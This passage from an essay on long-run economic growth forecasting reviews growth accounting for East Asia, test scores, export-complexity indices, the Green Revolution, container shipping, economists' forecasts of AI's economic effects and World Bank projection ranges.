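Young called Singapore's decline virtually unprecedented, but the other three rates were not unusually high. Earlier studies with similar methods had found productivity growth of 4.1 per cent a year in Japan from 1952 to 1973, 3.4 per cent in Italy over the same years and 2.0 per cent in Brazil from 1950 to 1980. East Asia stood out for how much labour and capital it had added. Birth rates fell and more women took jobs, so a larger share of the population worked. The proportion of South Korean workers with at least some secondary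 education rose from 27 to 75 per cent.

If Young was right, the planners of 1961 had good reason to concentrate on capital, but they underestimated how much of it East Asians would accumulate. Rosenstein-Rodan's figures implied that South Korea would keep investing 9 per cent of its output, not counting the replacement of worn-out equipment. By Young's figures, which include replacement, South Korea was investing about 20 per cent by the mid-1960s and nearly 40 per cent by 1991. Putting the right investment rate into the old formula would have produced a much better forecast, but nobody had a way to predict that South Koreans would save so much.

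Young's results also count against the idea that a country learns in its factories. In Taiwan, productivity grew faster in services, at 2.5 per cent a year, than in manufacturing, at 1.5 per cent, although in South Korea it grew fastest in manufacturing, at 2.9 per cent.

### Krugman's comparison with the Soviet Union

Paul Krugman brought this research to a wide audience in 1994 with *The Myth of Asia's Miracle*, which compared East Asia with the Soviet Union of the 1950s. The Soviet economy had also grown fast by moving people into factories and investing heavily. Economists who used growth accounting correctly predicted that it would slow down, while Western commentators expected it to overtake America's.

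His argument rests on diminishing returns. In his example, each worker starts with 10,000 dollars' worth of equipment and produces 10,000 dollars' worth of goods a year. The country invests 20 per cent of its output, or 2,000 dollars per worker, and new equipment earns a return of 40 per cent. Output therefore rises by 800 dollars in the first year, or 8 per cent. By the time each worker has 20,000 dollars of equipment, output has reached only 14,000 dollars and the return has dropped to perhaps 30 per cent. The country still invests 20 per cent of its output, but this now adds 840 dollars, so growth has slowed to 6 per cent.

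Singapore could not repeat the increases behind its growth. The share of its population in work had risen from 27 to 51 per cent, and Krugman pointed out that it could not double again. Investment had risen from 11 to over 40 per cent of output, and he thought a share of 70 per cent would be ridiculous.

### Objections to the accounting

Economists did not settle the argument. Park and Lau (2015) list several studies that attribute growth mainly to accumulation, and others that credit government policies that helped firms absorb foreign technology and export. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers do the subtraction.

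The weights are one difficulty. Young gave labour 68 per cent of South Korea's income outside farming. Pyo and Ha, who studied the whole economy from 1953 to 2003, gave it an average of 45 per cent and found that productivity had fallen by 0.26 per cent a year. Putting their weight into Young's figures takes his estimate for South Korea from 1.6 per cent to zero:

10.4 − (0.55 × 13.7) − (0.45 × 6.4) = 0.0

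A large part of South Korea's measured productivity growth depends on how much of the income of shopkeepers and other self-employed people a researcher counts as wages.

Chang-Tai Hsieh made a more damaging objection in 2002, about Singapore. Capital there grew three percentage points a year faster than output for 24 years, so the amount of capital per unit of output roughly doubled. If its owners kept receiving the same share of income, the return on each dollar of capital should have halved, but Hsieh found that market returns had hardly changed. He then calculated productivity growth from wages and returns instead of from quantities, which should give the same answer if the data are consistent. The two methods roughly agreed for South Korea and Hong Kong. Hsieh's estimate was about one point a year higher than Young's method gives for Taiwan, and more than two points higher for Singapore,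 the case Krugman had relied on most.

Growth accounting can also credit capital with growth that results from better knowledge. When people learn better methods, machines become more profitable and firms buy more of them. Suppose productivity grows by 1.6 per cent a year, capital earns 32 per cent of income, and firms invest enough for capital to grow as fast as output. Output per worker then grows by 1.6 ÷ 0.68, or about 2.4 per cent a year. Growth accounting attributes 0.8 percentage points of that to capital, although firms would not have bought the extra machines without the better methods. In South Korea, output per worker outside farming grew by 5.0 per cent a year, so on this view productivity accounts for almost half of that growth rather than a third.

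Pyo and Ha accept part of both accounts. They think their result for the whole economy confirms Krugman's claim, but they also find productivity growth of 3.05 per cent a year in manufacturing. They attribute this growth to learning by doing, imported machinery, and scientists and engineers who came home from abroad. South Korea needed people who knew how to run the machines it was accumulating so quickly, and a calculation that adds up the cost of the machines cannot separate the contribution of that knowledge from that of the machines themselves.

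### How Krugman's expectations fared

Krugman correctly expected East Asia to keep growing faster than the West for at least another decade, but more slowly than before. South Korea and Taiwan each grew by nearly 7 per cent a year per head between 1966 and 1990, and by between 4 and 5 per cent from 1994 to 2010. Singapore's growth slowed from 6.6 per cent to about 3.5. He also thought Japan might never overtake the United States in income per head, although the trend since 1973 implied that it would do so in 2002. Japan's income per head was 83 per cent of America's in 1992 and has since fallen below 70 per cent.

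He had predicted a gradual slowdown caused by diminishing returns, and his article did not discuss short-term foreign debt or fixed exchange rates. Many people nevertheless took the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998 as proof that he had been right. South Korea's output fell by 7 per cent in 1998 and passed its earlier peak the following year.

Krugman underestimated China's growth. He considered 7 per cent a year more realistic than the 10 per cent of the preceding years, but output grew by about 10 per cent a year from 1994 to 2010, so extending the trend would have been almost exactly right. His forecast of the size of China's economy was still close. Starting from a World Bank estimate that it was 40 per cent as large as America's, he calculated that 7 per cent growth would bring it to 82 per cent by 2010. On current purchasing-power figures, it was roughly 80 per cent. Statisticians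 later decided that China had been much poorer in the 1990s than the World Bank then believed, and the Bank's overestimate had offset Krugman's underestimate of growth.

His success with the smaller economies does not show that growth accounting forecasts well. The rule that shrinks past growth towards the world average, with persistence of 0.25, would have cut a forecast for Singapore from 6.6 per cent to about 3.2 without any data on capital or schooling. Convergence would also have slowed these economies as they approached the richest countries' income. Productivity growth, bad luck and catching up could each explain the slowdown, so economists cannot tell from it which was responsible.

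### What pupils know and how long they attend

School enrolment had always been a poor way to distinguish South Korea from the Philippines. According to Pyo and Ha, as late as 1970, 46 per cent of Filipinos of secondary age were enrolled, compared with 42 per cent of South Koreans. In 2012 the economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann argued that researchers should measure what pupils had learned rather than how many years they had spent in class.

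They combined international mathematics and science tests taken between 1964 and 2003 into one average score for each of 50 countries, on a scale where one point is the standard deviation among pupils in rich countries. In their regressions for 1960 to 2000, years of schooling and initial income accounted for about 25 per cent of the variation in growth. Adding test scores raised this to 73 per cent. Each extra point was associated with about 2 percentage points more growth a year, and years of schooling no longer made a detectable difference.

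South Korea's average was about 5.3 and that of the Philippines about 3.6, one of the lowest in the sample. The 1.7-point difference implies that South Korea should have grown about 3.4 percentage points a year faster than an otherwise similar Philippines, but the real gap was larger. Sarel (1995), in *Growth in East Asia*, calculated that the average South Korean was 638 per cent richer in 1990 than in 1960, a growth rate of 6.9 per cent a year, while the Philippines grew by less than 2 per cent a year. Still, no other single variable comes so close to explaining why two countries with such similar enrolment grew at such different rates.

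The test scores may partly be a result of the growth that they are supposed to explain. Only 12 countries took part in the first large test, in 1964, and Japan and Israel were the only ones in Asia. South Korea and the Philippines first took the same test in the early 1980s, when South Korea had been growing fast for 20 years. By then South Korea could pay for better teachers and smaller classes, and parents there could afford private tutors.

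Hanushek and Woessmann checked their result in several ways. In a smaller group of countries, scores from tests up to 1984 were still associated with growth in later years. They also compared immigrants in the United States who came from the same country. If that country had high test scores, immigrants who had gone to school there earned more than those who had moved as children and attended American schools. If it had low scores, they earned less. This comparison is fairly good evidence that schools differ in how much useful skill they teach, but weaker evidence that skills explain as much of national growth as the regression suggests.

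In 2017 Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye used the same scores as a forecaster would have to, by relating them to growth from 1995 to 2014, a period that began near the end of the testing. They found a much weaker link. Some weakening is to be expected, because growth persists poorly from one period to the next. But the scores explain little of the later growth, compared with three quarters of past growth, so they are not much help to a lender.

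A lender in 1961 would have had almost no evidence of how much pupils in the two countries were learning. An American commission under Paul Monroe had tested about 32,000 Filipino pupils in 1925 and found them far behind Americans of the same grade, especially in reading English, the language they were taught in but seldom spoke at home. This suggested that high enrolment might not mean much. But nobody had given the same tests in Korea, so the results could not have shown that Korean pupils were learning more.

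### Inferring knowledge from exports

In *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity* (2009), César Hidalgo and Ricardo Hausmann proposed measuring a country's knowledge by looking at its exports instead of testing its people. They reasoned that a country can export lathes only if it has people who can cast metal, cut gears, keep accounts and deliver on time, so its exports should show what its people can do together. Lucas had argued that growth comes from moving to new goods. Consistent with this, a student of Dani Rodrik's, quoted in *Unconditional Convergence and a Theory of Economic Miracles*, had found that countries grew fastest when they exported goods that others still made much more productively, because the exporters had more to learn.

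Economic complexity is a measure of a country's productive knowledge, inferred from how many products it exports and how few other countries export them. The calculation starts with a table of countries and products. A country gets a 1 for a product if the product's share of its exports is at least as large as the product's share of world trade. If radios make up 3 per cent of world trade and 6 per cent of a country's exports, for example, the country gets a 1 for radios. Here is an invented world with three countries and four products:

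| | Rice | Shirts | Radios | Lathes | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Country B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Country C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ubiquity | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | |

Diversity is the number of products a country exports, and ubiquity is the number of countries that export a product. Neither is enough alone. Few countries export diamonds, but that is because few have them in the ground. Hidalgo and Hausmann therefore used each measure to correct the other:

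1. For each product, average the diversity of the countries that export it. Rice gets (2 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.5, shirts get 2.5, and radios and lathes get 3.
2. For each country, average the scores of its products. A gets (2.5 + 3 + 3) ÷ 3 = 2.83, B gets 2.0 and C gets 1.5.
3. Repeat, using the new country scores in place of diversity. The next round gives 2.69, 2.08 and 1.75.

The scores move closer together with each round, but the gaps between them settle into fixed proportions. The economic complexity index is this pattern of gaps, rescaled so that the average country scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1. In the example, A scores 1.33, B −0.24 and C −1.08. (In linear algebra terms, the index is the eigenvector for the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix that converts one round's country scores into the next round's.) Diamonds now lose their advantage, because most countries that export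 them export little else.

The index may not measure knowledge. Penny Mealy, Doyne Farmer and Alexander Teytelboym showed in 2019 that the same mathematics is a standard way of grouping similar things. On their reading, the index places countries along a line according to how similar their exports are. Rich countries export similar goods, so they end up together at one end. The index could still be useful for forecasting, but a high score would then mean that a country exports what rich countries export, whatever its people know. The index also leaves out most services and everything a country makes only for itself.

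### From complexity to a growth forecast

Countries with more complex economies tend to have higher incomes, and Hidalgo and Hausmann expected a country that was poor for its level of complexity to grow until its income matched its capabilities. Temple and Johnson's equation works the same way but uses an index of social development instead of exports. *The Atlas of Economic Complexity* (2011), by Hausmann, Hidalgo and their colleagues at Harvard and MIT, used complexity to forecast growth. It estimated that a country one standard deviation more complex than another with the same income would grow about 1.6 percentage points a year faster.

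The first *Atlas* ranked 128 countries by expected growth in income per head up to 2020, with China, India and Thailand at the top. China was a good choice, though an unsurprising one by 2011, and its income per head grew by more than 6 per cent a year. India's grew by over 4 per cent a year, even with the pandemic at the end of the period. Thailand grew by about 3 per cent a year in the decade to 2019 and then shrank in 2020. Because the index was built from exports, it reflected Thailand's sophisticated export industry, much of it owned by Japanese car and electronics firms, but not its political trouble, which included two military coups between 2006 and 2014.

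Harvard's Growth Lab has issued new projections regularly since then. The set it published in 2017 covered growth of total output up to 2025, so its period has now ended. These are the two countries that headed its list, with China for comparison. The outcomes are approximate averages of official figures:

| Country | Projected growth of output to 2025 (% a year) | Actual growth, 2015–25 (% a year) |
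|---|---|---|
| India | 7.7 | about 6 |
| Uganda | 7.7 | about 5 |
| China | 4.4 | about 5.5 |

The Growth Lab expected India to grow more than three percentage points a year faster than China, but the actual difference was about half a point. The pandemic explains some of the shortfall in India and Uganda, but it also slowed growth in China. These are the extreme cases. The highest forecasts in any list are mostly too high, and the errors for the other countries were probably smaller. But an investor who read the announcement would have noticed the same countries.

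The projections also changed more than a measure of accumulated knowledge should. The Growth Lab projected that India would grow by 7.0 per cent a year in the period to 2024, then by 7.7 per cent in the period to 2025 and 7.9 per cent in the period to 2026. A country does not acquire much productive knowledge in two years, and the three periods overlap almost completely, so much of the increase must have come from new data or changes to the model.

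### The fitness method

A group of physicists in Rome, led by Luciano Pietronero, thought Hidalgo and Hausmann had been wrong to use averages. If a country that exports lathes and radios also starts exporting rice, its average falls, even though it can still do everything it could before. In 2012 the group proposed adding up the values of a country's products instead, and called the total the country's fitness. They also let the least capable exporter largely determine a product's value, since anything a country with few skills can sell probably requires few skills. In the three-country example, after two rounds rice has a value of 0.34, shirts 0.61, and radios and lathes 1.53 each.

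They place a country on a chart by its income and fitness, find countries that were near the same point in earlier years, and base the forecast on where those countries went over the next five years, rather than on a fitted equation. Weather forecasters once worked in a similar way, by looking up past days with similar pressure maps. Andrea Tacchella, Dario Mazzilli and Pietronero reported in 2018 that their five-year forecasts were over 25 per cent more accurate than the International Monetary Fund's. The errors in the two sets of forecasts were also unrelated, so combining them would probably improve accuracy further.

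This is the best forecasting result that any measure of knowledge has produced, because the comparison is with forecasts that an institution had published. The test covers short periods, though, and five-year windows that start a year apart share four of their years, so it contains fewer independent results than windows. Beating the Fund's forecasts is also easier than it sounds. For the Asian economies of 1961, predicting the same growth for every country was more accurate than the expert's forecasts.

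The group also found that its method works much better in some parts of the chart than in others. Countries with high fitness for their income have tended to move towards higher income, while countries with low fitness have had very different outcomes from similar starting points. South Korea would have been hard to place in 1961. Comparable trade figures by product begin only in 1962, and by Lucas's account 86 per cent of its exports in 1960 were primary commodities, against 96 per cent for the Philippines. Neither index could have reflected South Korea's ability to make wigs, plywood and shirts until its exporters began selling them.

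## Inventions that forecasters could not include

A country's exports may show what its people can already make, but its growth also depends on what people invent later. The philosopher Karl Popper thought this made the course of history impossible to predict. Two new technologies changed Asia's prospects after 1961: high-yielding wheat and rice, and the shipping container. Leaving them out made some forecasts too pessimistic, but it explains little of why forecasters ranked the countries so inaccurately.

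### Popper's argument

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked theories, above all Marxism, that claim to have found laws of history and use them to predict its next stages. The core of his argument is:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can use scientific methods to predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of human history.

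Popper's argument depends mostly on his claim that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", which the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes from his preface. Anyone who could have fully described the transistor in 1930 would have invented it then. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outgrow the food supply but could not have known what people would later learn about farming and birth control.

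Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the argument depends on a definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but nobody knows now, of course nobody knows it now. This does not show that there will be much future knowledge, or that it will matter. The evidence for that has to come from the past, which contains many discoveries that nobody expected. The article also mentions a weaker reply, that some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build one.

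Popper himself limited his claim. He accepted that economists could predict what would happen under stated conditions, so conditional projections survive his argument.

### Forecasting the pace of invention

A growth forecast only needs to estimate how much future inventions will add to output, not what they will be, just as a fire insurer can estimate how many houses will burn next year without knowing which ones. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts growth in output per hour at 2.2 per cent a year since 1947 for American businesses outside farming. Nobody in 1947 could have listed the inventions behind that growth, but a forecast of 2 per cent a year would have been close. Growth slowed to 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019, so a forecast based on the long-run average would have overestimated output per hour in 2019 by about 9 per cent.

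This record does not guarantee that the pace will stay the same. It may also look steady partly because the statistics leave out much of the effect of inventions. Fogel pointed out that national accounts count an hour of a doctor's time as no more effective than it was before antibiotics. By his rough estimate, allowing for better health care and education and for more leisure would raise estimated American growth over the twentieth century from 2.0 to 3.6 per cent a year. Americans would have become 34 times as rich instead of 7 times. A forecaster could therefore predict measured income well and still miss much of the change in how people live.

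Poor countries depend less on new inventions than on adopting existing ones, as Lin and Sachs argued. The textile mills, steelworks and shipyards that South Korea built after 1961 mostly used existing technology. Fogel based his own forecast for East Asia on changes of this kind, which did not require him to guess at an invention. In China in 2000, a worker in industry produced about seven times as much as one in farming. He estimated that moving workers off the land, together with a small rise in the share of people with jobs, could account for 30 per cent of China's growth. He also expected more people to finish secondary school and university.

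Unforeseeable inventions are probably not the main source of error in growth forecasts. Much of American growth comes from new technology, yet it has been fairly steady, while growth in poor countries has varied enormously.

### Misjudging inventions that already exist

Even people who know about an invention often fail to see what it will do. The economist Nathan Rosenberg collected examples from major twentieth-century technologies in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996). Guglielmo Marconi, the inventor of radio, expected ships and newspapers to use it for private messages. When others proposed broadcasting, a future leader of the industry could think of no regular use for it except Sunday sermons.

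Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, at first refused to patent the laser because light had never been important in communications. By the early 1990s, cables that carried laser light under the Atlantic could handle nearly 1.5 million conversations at once, compared with 138 for the best transatlantic cable in 1966.

The lawyers' mistake was understandable, because the laser was of little use to a telephone company without optical fibre. Inventions also tend to be crude at first. The first electronic digital computer had 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a huge room, so IBM's president, Thomas Watson, may have been right that few customers would want such a machine. He did not foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become. In 1940 an American scientific committee concluded that a gas turbine for aircraft would have to weigh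 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

Rosenberg preferred the word "ignorance" to "uncertainty" for such cases, because nobody could usefully assign odds to the possible outcomes. Forecast intervals based on past growth have the same problem, because they allow for new inventions only if their effects resemble those of earlier ones.

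He chose inventions that turned out to be important, so his examples are nearly all underestimates. People have also overestimated inventions, as when some in the 1950s expected nuclear power to make electricity almost free. A forecaster who raised every growth forecast to allow for overlooked uses could easily be too optimistic.

The two technologies that mattered most for Asian forecasts were already in early use when Rosenstein-Rodan made his projections. Container ships had been sailing for nearly five years, and Mexican farmers were growing improved wheat. Forecasters had to judge how far these inventions would spread.

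### The famine forecasts

In the late 1960s many analysts expected Asia to run out of food. William and Paul Paddock argued in *Famine 1975!* (1967) that the United States would soon have too little spare grain for every hungry country, and should send none to India. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Fogel recalls that analysts also expected population growth to stifle the region's economic growth.

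They had reasons to worry. Public health campaigns had raised life expectancy in India from 32 years in 1950 to 51 in 1968, while women were still having more than five children on average. In 1961 and 1962, people in China, India and Thailand had roughly as little to eat as the English and French at the end of the eighteenth century. But both the food supply and birth rates then changed in ways that the forecasts had not allowed for:

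| Country | Calories per person per day, 1961 | Calories, 2000 | Births per woman, 1970 | Births per woman, 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,725 (1962) | 2,979 | 4.8 | 2.7 (1981) |
| India | 2,073 | 2,489 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Indonesia | 1,727 | 2,913 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Thailand | 1,938 | 2,459 | 5.0 | 3.5 |

Bangladesh had a famine in 1974, but no famine reached the scale that Ehrlich had predicted. China's population nearly doubled between 1962 and 2000, yet the calories eaten per person rose by 73 per cent.

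In the 1950s, many demographers predicted that birth rates would fall soon after death rates, as part of what they called the demographic transition. When birth rates stayed high through the 1960s, some rejected the theory. Soon afterwards, births fell sharply in much of Asia, as the theory had predicted but later than demographers had expected.

### The new wheat and rice

The growth in food supply came largely from the Green Revolution, the spread of crop varieties that scientists bred to produce more grain. Traditional wheat and rice plants are tall and tend to fall over when farmers use a lot of fertiliser. Breeders developed shorter plants with stiffer stalks. These plants could support heavier grain and put more of their energy into producing it.

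*Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) gives the dates for the development and spread of short wheat varieties. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for wheat research in Mexico from the 1940s, and breeders began work on short varieties in the mid-1950s. Norman Borlaug, who led the research, took seeds to India in 1963, and India and Pakistan released the new wheats to farmers in 1965. By 1970, farmers in South Asia had planted nearly 10 million hectares with them.

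Donors founded the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines in 1960. In 1962 its scientists made the cross that produced IR8, their first widely grown variety, which they released in 1966. Around 1960 India's whole rice programme made at most a few dozen crosses a year, while the institute soon averaged over 2,500.

Rosenstein-Rodan could therefore have known in 1961 that the research was under way, but not that it would succeed. The Paddocks and Ehrlich had better evidence, because both books appeared after farmers in India had begun planting the new wheat, but they underestimated how quickly it would spread.

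### Estimating incomes without the new seeds

Gollin and colleagues estimated how much poorer developing countries would have been without these varieties. They used the dates on which international research centres first released new varieties of each crop. The centres gave the seeds away, and the release dates did not depend on any one country's growth prospects. Simply comparing adopters with non-adopters would have been less reliable, because well-run countries may have adopted the seeds sooner.

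They first compared different crops in the same country and year. A drought or a bad government affects all of a country's crops, so this comparison helps isolate the effect of the seeds. Before new varieties of a crop were released, its yield (output per hectare) moved in line with the yields of other crops. Ten years after a release, it was 9 per cent higher relative to them, and after 40 years it was 75 per cent higher. On average, the new varieties added 1.3 percentage points a year to yield growth for cereals and 0.9 points for root crops.

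The team then used what each country had grown in 1961 to 1964 to predict its gain:

predicted yield = sum over crops of (crop's share of output before 1965) × e^(extra yield growth × years since release)

Suppose one country grows 80 per cent rice and 20 per cent cassava, and another grows the reverse. New rice varieties arrived in 1966 and new cassava varieties in 1984. If the two crops match the average figures for cereals and root crops, by 1986 rice yields are about 30 per cent higher than they would have been without the new varieties, and cassava yields are 2 per cent higher. The predicted gain is 24 per cent in the first country and 7 per cent in the second.

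Finally, the team tested whether income per head grew faster where the predicted gain was larger and more people worked in farming. Countries that specialised in wheat, rice and maize had grown at about the same rate as other countries before 1965, but began to pull ahead about ten years later.

In a country with 70 per cent of its workers in farming, a predicted yield gain of 10 per cent is associated with an estimated increase in income of about 20 per cent. One reason the effect is so large is that actual yields rose by more than the formula predicts, because farmers switched to the improved crops and used the best land for them. Fewer people then had to farm, and many moved to jobs where they produced more. Families also had fewer children, so a larger share of the population was of working age. This change in the population accounts for about a fifth of the effect on income.

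These are the results for 83 developing countries, with incomes adjusted for purchasing power:

| | Actual | New seeds 10 years later | New seeds 25 years later | No new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head in 2010 (dollars) | 7,580 | 6,306 | 4,885 | 3,693 |
| Growth per head, 1965–2010 (% a year) | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Population in 2010 (millions) | 5,296 | 5,519 | 5,850 | 6,231 |

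The last column is the least believable because it assumes that no company or national programme would ever have bred similar crops and that no other source of growth would have replaced them. Gollin and colleagues consider a delay of at least ten years more realistic. A forecaster in 1965 who expected the new seeds ten years too late but got everything else right would have underestimated growth by 0.4 percentage points a year.

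Even that may be too much. To show that such a large effect was plausible, the team assumed that people outside farming produce three times as much as farmers. Some of that difference may come from schooling or skills that farmers who move to the city lack. The team could also have mistaken the effects of other changes at the time for effects of the seeds. South Korea and Indonesia, for example, grew a lot of rice but also reformed their economic policies in the mid-1960s. The team's checks on growth before 1965 cannot rule this out.

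### Faster growth everywhere or a new ranking

Some inventions raise growth by a similar amount in every country, while others help some countries much more. If an invention adds one percentage point everywhere, every forecast that left it out is one point too low, but the ranking of countries doesn't change. Correcting Rosenstein-Rodan's general pessimism about the 12 Asian economies removes only about a quarter of his average error. Unforeseen inventions that helped all 12 equally could therefore account for no more than that quarter, and for none of his mistakes in ranking.

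The Green Revolution helped some countries more than others, but this does not explain the errors in Rosenstein-Rodan's ranking. India, Pakistan and Burma stood to gain much from the new seeds, because most of their workers farmed and they grew large amounts of rice or wheat. Hong Kong and Singapore had almost no farmland. His projections for India, Pakistan and Burma were already too high, and foreseeing the seeds would have given him reason to raise those projections further. The effect on incomes also became visible only around 1975, a year before his projections ended.

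The seeds are more useful for explaining why Asia outgrew Africa. Many African countries relied on cassava, sorghum and millet, and breeders released improved varieties of these only in the 1980s. Yields of sorghum and millet then rose only modestly. Gollin and colleagues estimate that getting the new seeds when they did, instead of ten years later, raised countries' income in 2010 by 23 per cent in the third best placed to benefit and by 12 per cent in the third worst placed. The difference in growth between the two groups is about 0.2 percentage points a year, or 1.1 points when the comparison is with a world without the seeds. Kamarck could not have known in 1967 that African farmers would wait so long for better seeds, and the delay may be a small part of why his hopes for the continent failed.

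### Container shipping

The shipping container may better explain why some Asian economies overtook others, because it made exporting manufactured goods more profitable. Before containers, dockworkers loaded crates and sacks one at a time, which was slow and made theft easy. In April 1956 the American trucking businessman Malcom McLean shipped 58 containers from Newark to Houston. Marc Levinson's history *The Box* puts the cost of loading that ship at about 16 cents a ton, compared with nearly six dollars for loose cargo.

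A small fall in transport costs can greatly increase an exporter's profit. If a radio sells abroad for 100 dollars and costs 85 dollars to make and 10 dollars to ship, the maker earns 5 dollars. If the shipping cost falls to 5 dollars, the profit doubles. Container shipping helped makers of clothes and electronics more than exporters of ore or oil, which ships already carried cheaply in bulk. It therefore favoured South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore over countries that mainly exported raw materials.

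Container shipping came too late to have started the growth of Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea. Hong Kong and Singapore opened their first container terminals in 1972, and South Korea's exports had been rising quickly since the mid-1960s. Cheaper shipping probably helped the boom to last. Forecasters who foresaw the cheaper shipping would have had a reason to be less gloomy about Asian exports in general. To identify which countries would benefit most, they would also have had to predict which governments would encourage manufacturers to export.

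### Artificial intelligence

Forecasters already know about artificial intelligence (AI), but they disagree greatly about its effect on growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024 Acemoglu expected AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. The same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thought the economy could grow by 30 per cent a year or more.

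Acemoglu assumed that AI could reliably take over only a few valuable tasks in the near term. People who argue for explosive growth assume that it will do most work, including research, and that its discoveries will improve AI, which will then make more discoveries. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models in which "weak links" limit this process. AI might design a drug in a day, for example, but testing it on patients could still take years.

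Karger and colleagues also surveyed economists and other groups between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected American output to grow by about 2.5 per cent a year. Economists forecast that growth would reach only 3.5 per cent a year by 2050, even if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

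American output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This is close to the average since 1947, so any contribution from AI is still hard to see in the total. But the figure does not refute forecasts of explosive growth, because those forecasts are about AI that can do almost all human work.

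## From single numbers to ranges: long-run growth forecasts since the 1970s

Forecasters can't foresee the inventions, wars and financial crises of the coming decades, but they can allow for them by giving a range instead of a single number. The World Bank began publishing low and high growth projections for the developing world in the late 1970s, and its first ranges were much too narrow. Economists have since found ways to attach probabilities to a range and test it against past growth.

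### The World Bank's projections for the 1980s

The World Bank's *World Development Report, 1978* projected that the output of developing countries would grow by 5.7 per cent a year from 1975 to 1985. It offered the figure as a framework for discussing policy, "rather than as a forecast of the future". A year later the Bank lowered the figure to 5.2 per cent, mainly because countries had recovered more slowly than expected from the recession of 1974 and 1975.

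The World Bank's *World Development Report, 1979* projected growth to 1990 in three cases. In the base case, growth in the industrial countries rose from 3.4 per cent a year in the 1970s to 4.2 per cent in the 1980s. In the high case, it reached 4.9 per cent and these countries lowered their trade barriers. In the low case, it was 3.5 per cent and protection increased. The cases differed only in their assumptions about the world economy. In all three, the staff assumed that developing countries would adapt their policies fairly well.

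The outcomes come from the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects and the Developing Countries* (1992). All figures are for growth in income per head from 1980 to 1990, in per cent a year:

| Region | Low case | Base case | High case | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 4.3 | 5.6 | 7.1 | 6.3 |
| South Asia | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Latin America | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.9 | −0.5 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.6 | −2.5 |
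| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.7 | 1.0 to 1.4 | 1.9 to 2.2 | −0.9 |
| Industrial countries | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 2.4 |

The regional groups do not match exactly. For example, the 1979 projections left out China, whose growth raised East Asia's actual figure, and they counted Indonesia with South Asia. But no regrouping would bring Latin America or Africa inside the range. The base case projected that Latin Americans would be 37 per cent richer by 1990, but they were about 5 per cent poorer.

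Latin America's governments had borrowed heavily from foreign banks. In 1979 the World Bank's staff expected middle-income countries' debt payments to rise from 12 to 19 per cent of their export earnings by 1990, and thought such ratios did "not signal a general debt problem". Interest rates then rose sharply. In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not make its debt payments, and banks stopped lending to most of the region.

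Oil prices had jumped again before the World Bank published *World Development Report, 1980* (1980), and its staff had become more pessimistic. The report gave only a low and a high case, which averaged about 2.1 and 3.0 per cent a year per head over the decade for all developing countries. Actual growth was 1.2 per cent. Weighting countries by population instead of output raises the figure to 2.2 per cent, because India and China did well. The staff had warned that "major problems in capital markets" could lead to a much worse outcome than the low case, and such problems did occur, but the range did not allow for them.

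They also assumed that the price of oil would rise by 3 per cent a year after inflation, which would have made it a third higher by 1990. Instead, it fell by 6.6 per cent a year relative to the price of manufactured goods and had roughly halved by then. This helps to explain why the largest error was for the Middle East and North Africa.

Still, these projections were better than Rosenstein-Rodan's. If we take the midpoint of the two African figures, the base case was off by an average of 2.4 percentage points across the five developing regions. The average error would have been 3.3 points if the staff had projected their own average for every region, and 2.9 if they had extended each region's growth rate from the 1970s. The staff correctly put East Asia far ahead, but by 1979 it had been growing fast for 15 years, which was clear without a model.

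Three of the five developing regions grew more slowly than in the low case, and none grew faster than in the high case. A range made from scenarios is only as wide as the differences between them, and the staff had not said how likely growth was to fall within their range.

### How optimistic later forecasts were

*How good (or bad) are country projections?* (Hicks and Vaugeois 1990), a study by economists at the Bank, found that the Bank's country projections made between 1983 and 1985 had tended to overestimate output, most of all in Africa. Foreign capital had arrived roughly as expected, exports had done slightly better, and investment had fallen only slightly short. The main disappointment was that each unit of investment produced much less output than the projections assumed. In 1961, Rosenstein-Rodan had set this quantity at about one third of a unit for nearly every country.

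*World Bank forecasts and planning in the Third World*, a 1989 study from outside the Bank, also concluded that the Bank's growth projections were systematically biased. But the bias did not persist in the 1990s projections that Verbeek (1999) examined in *The World Bank's Unified Survey projections*. These projections, which covered 23 countries for up to three years ahead, were not optimistic overall. They were inaccurate but improving, and at least as accurate as those of the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

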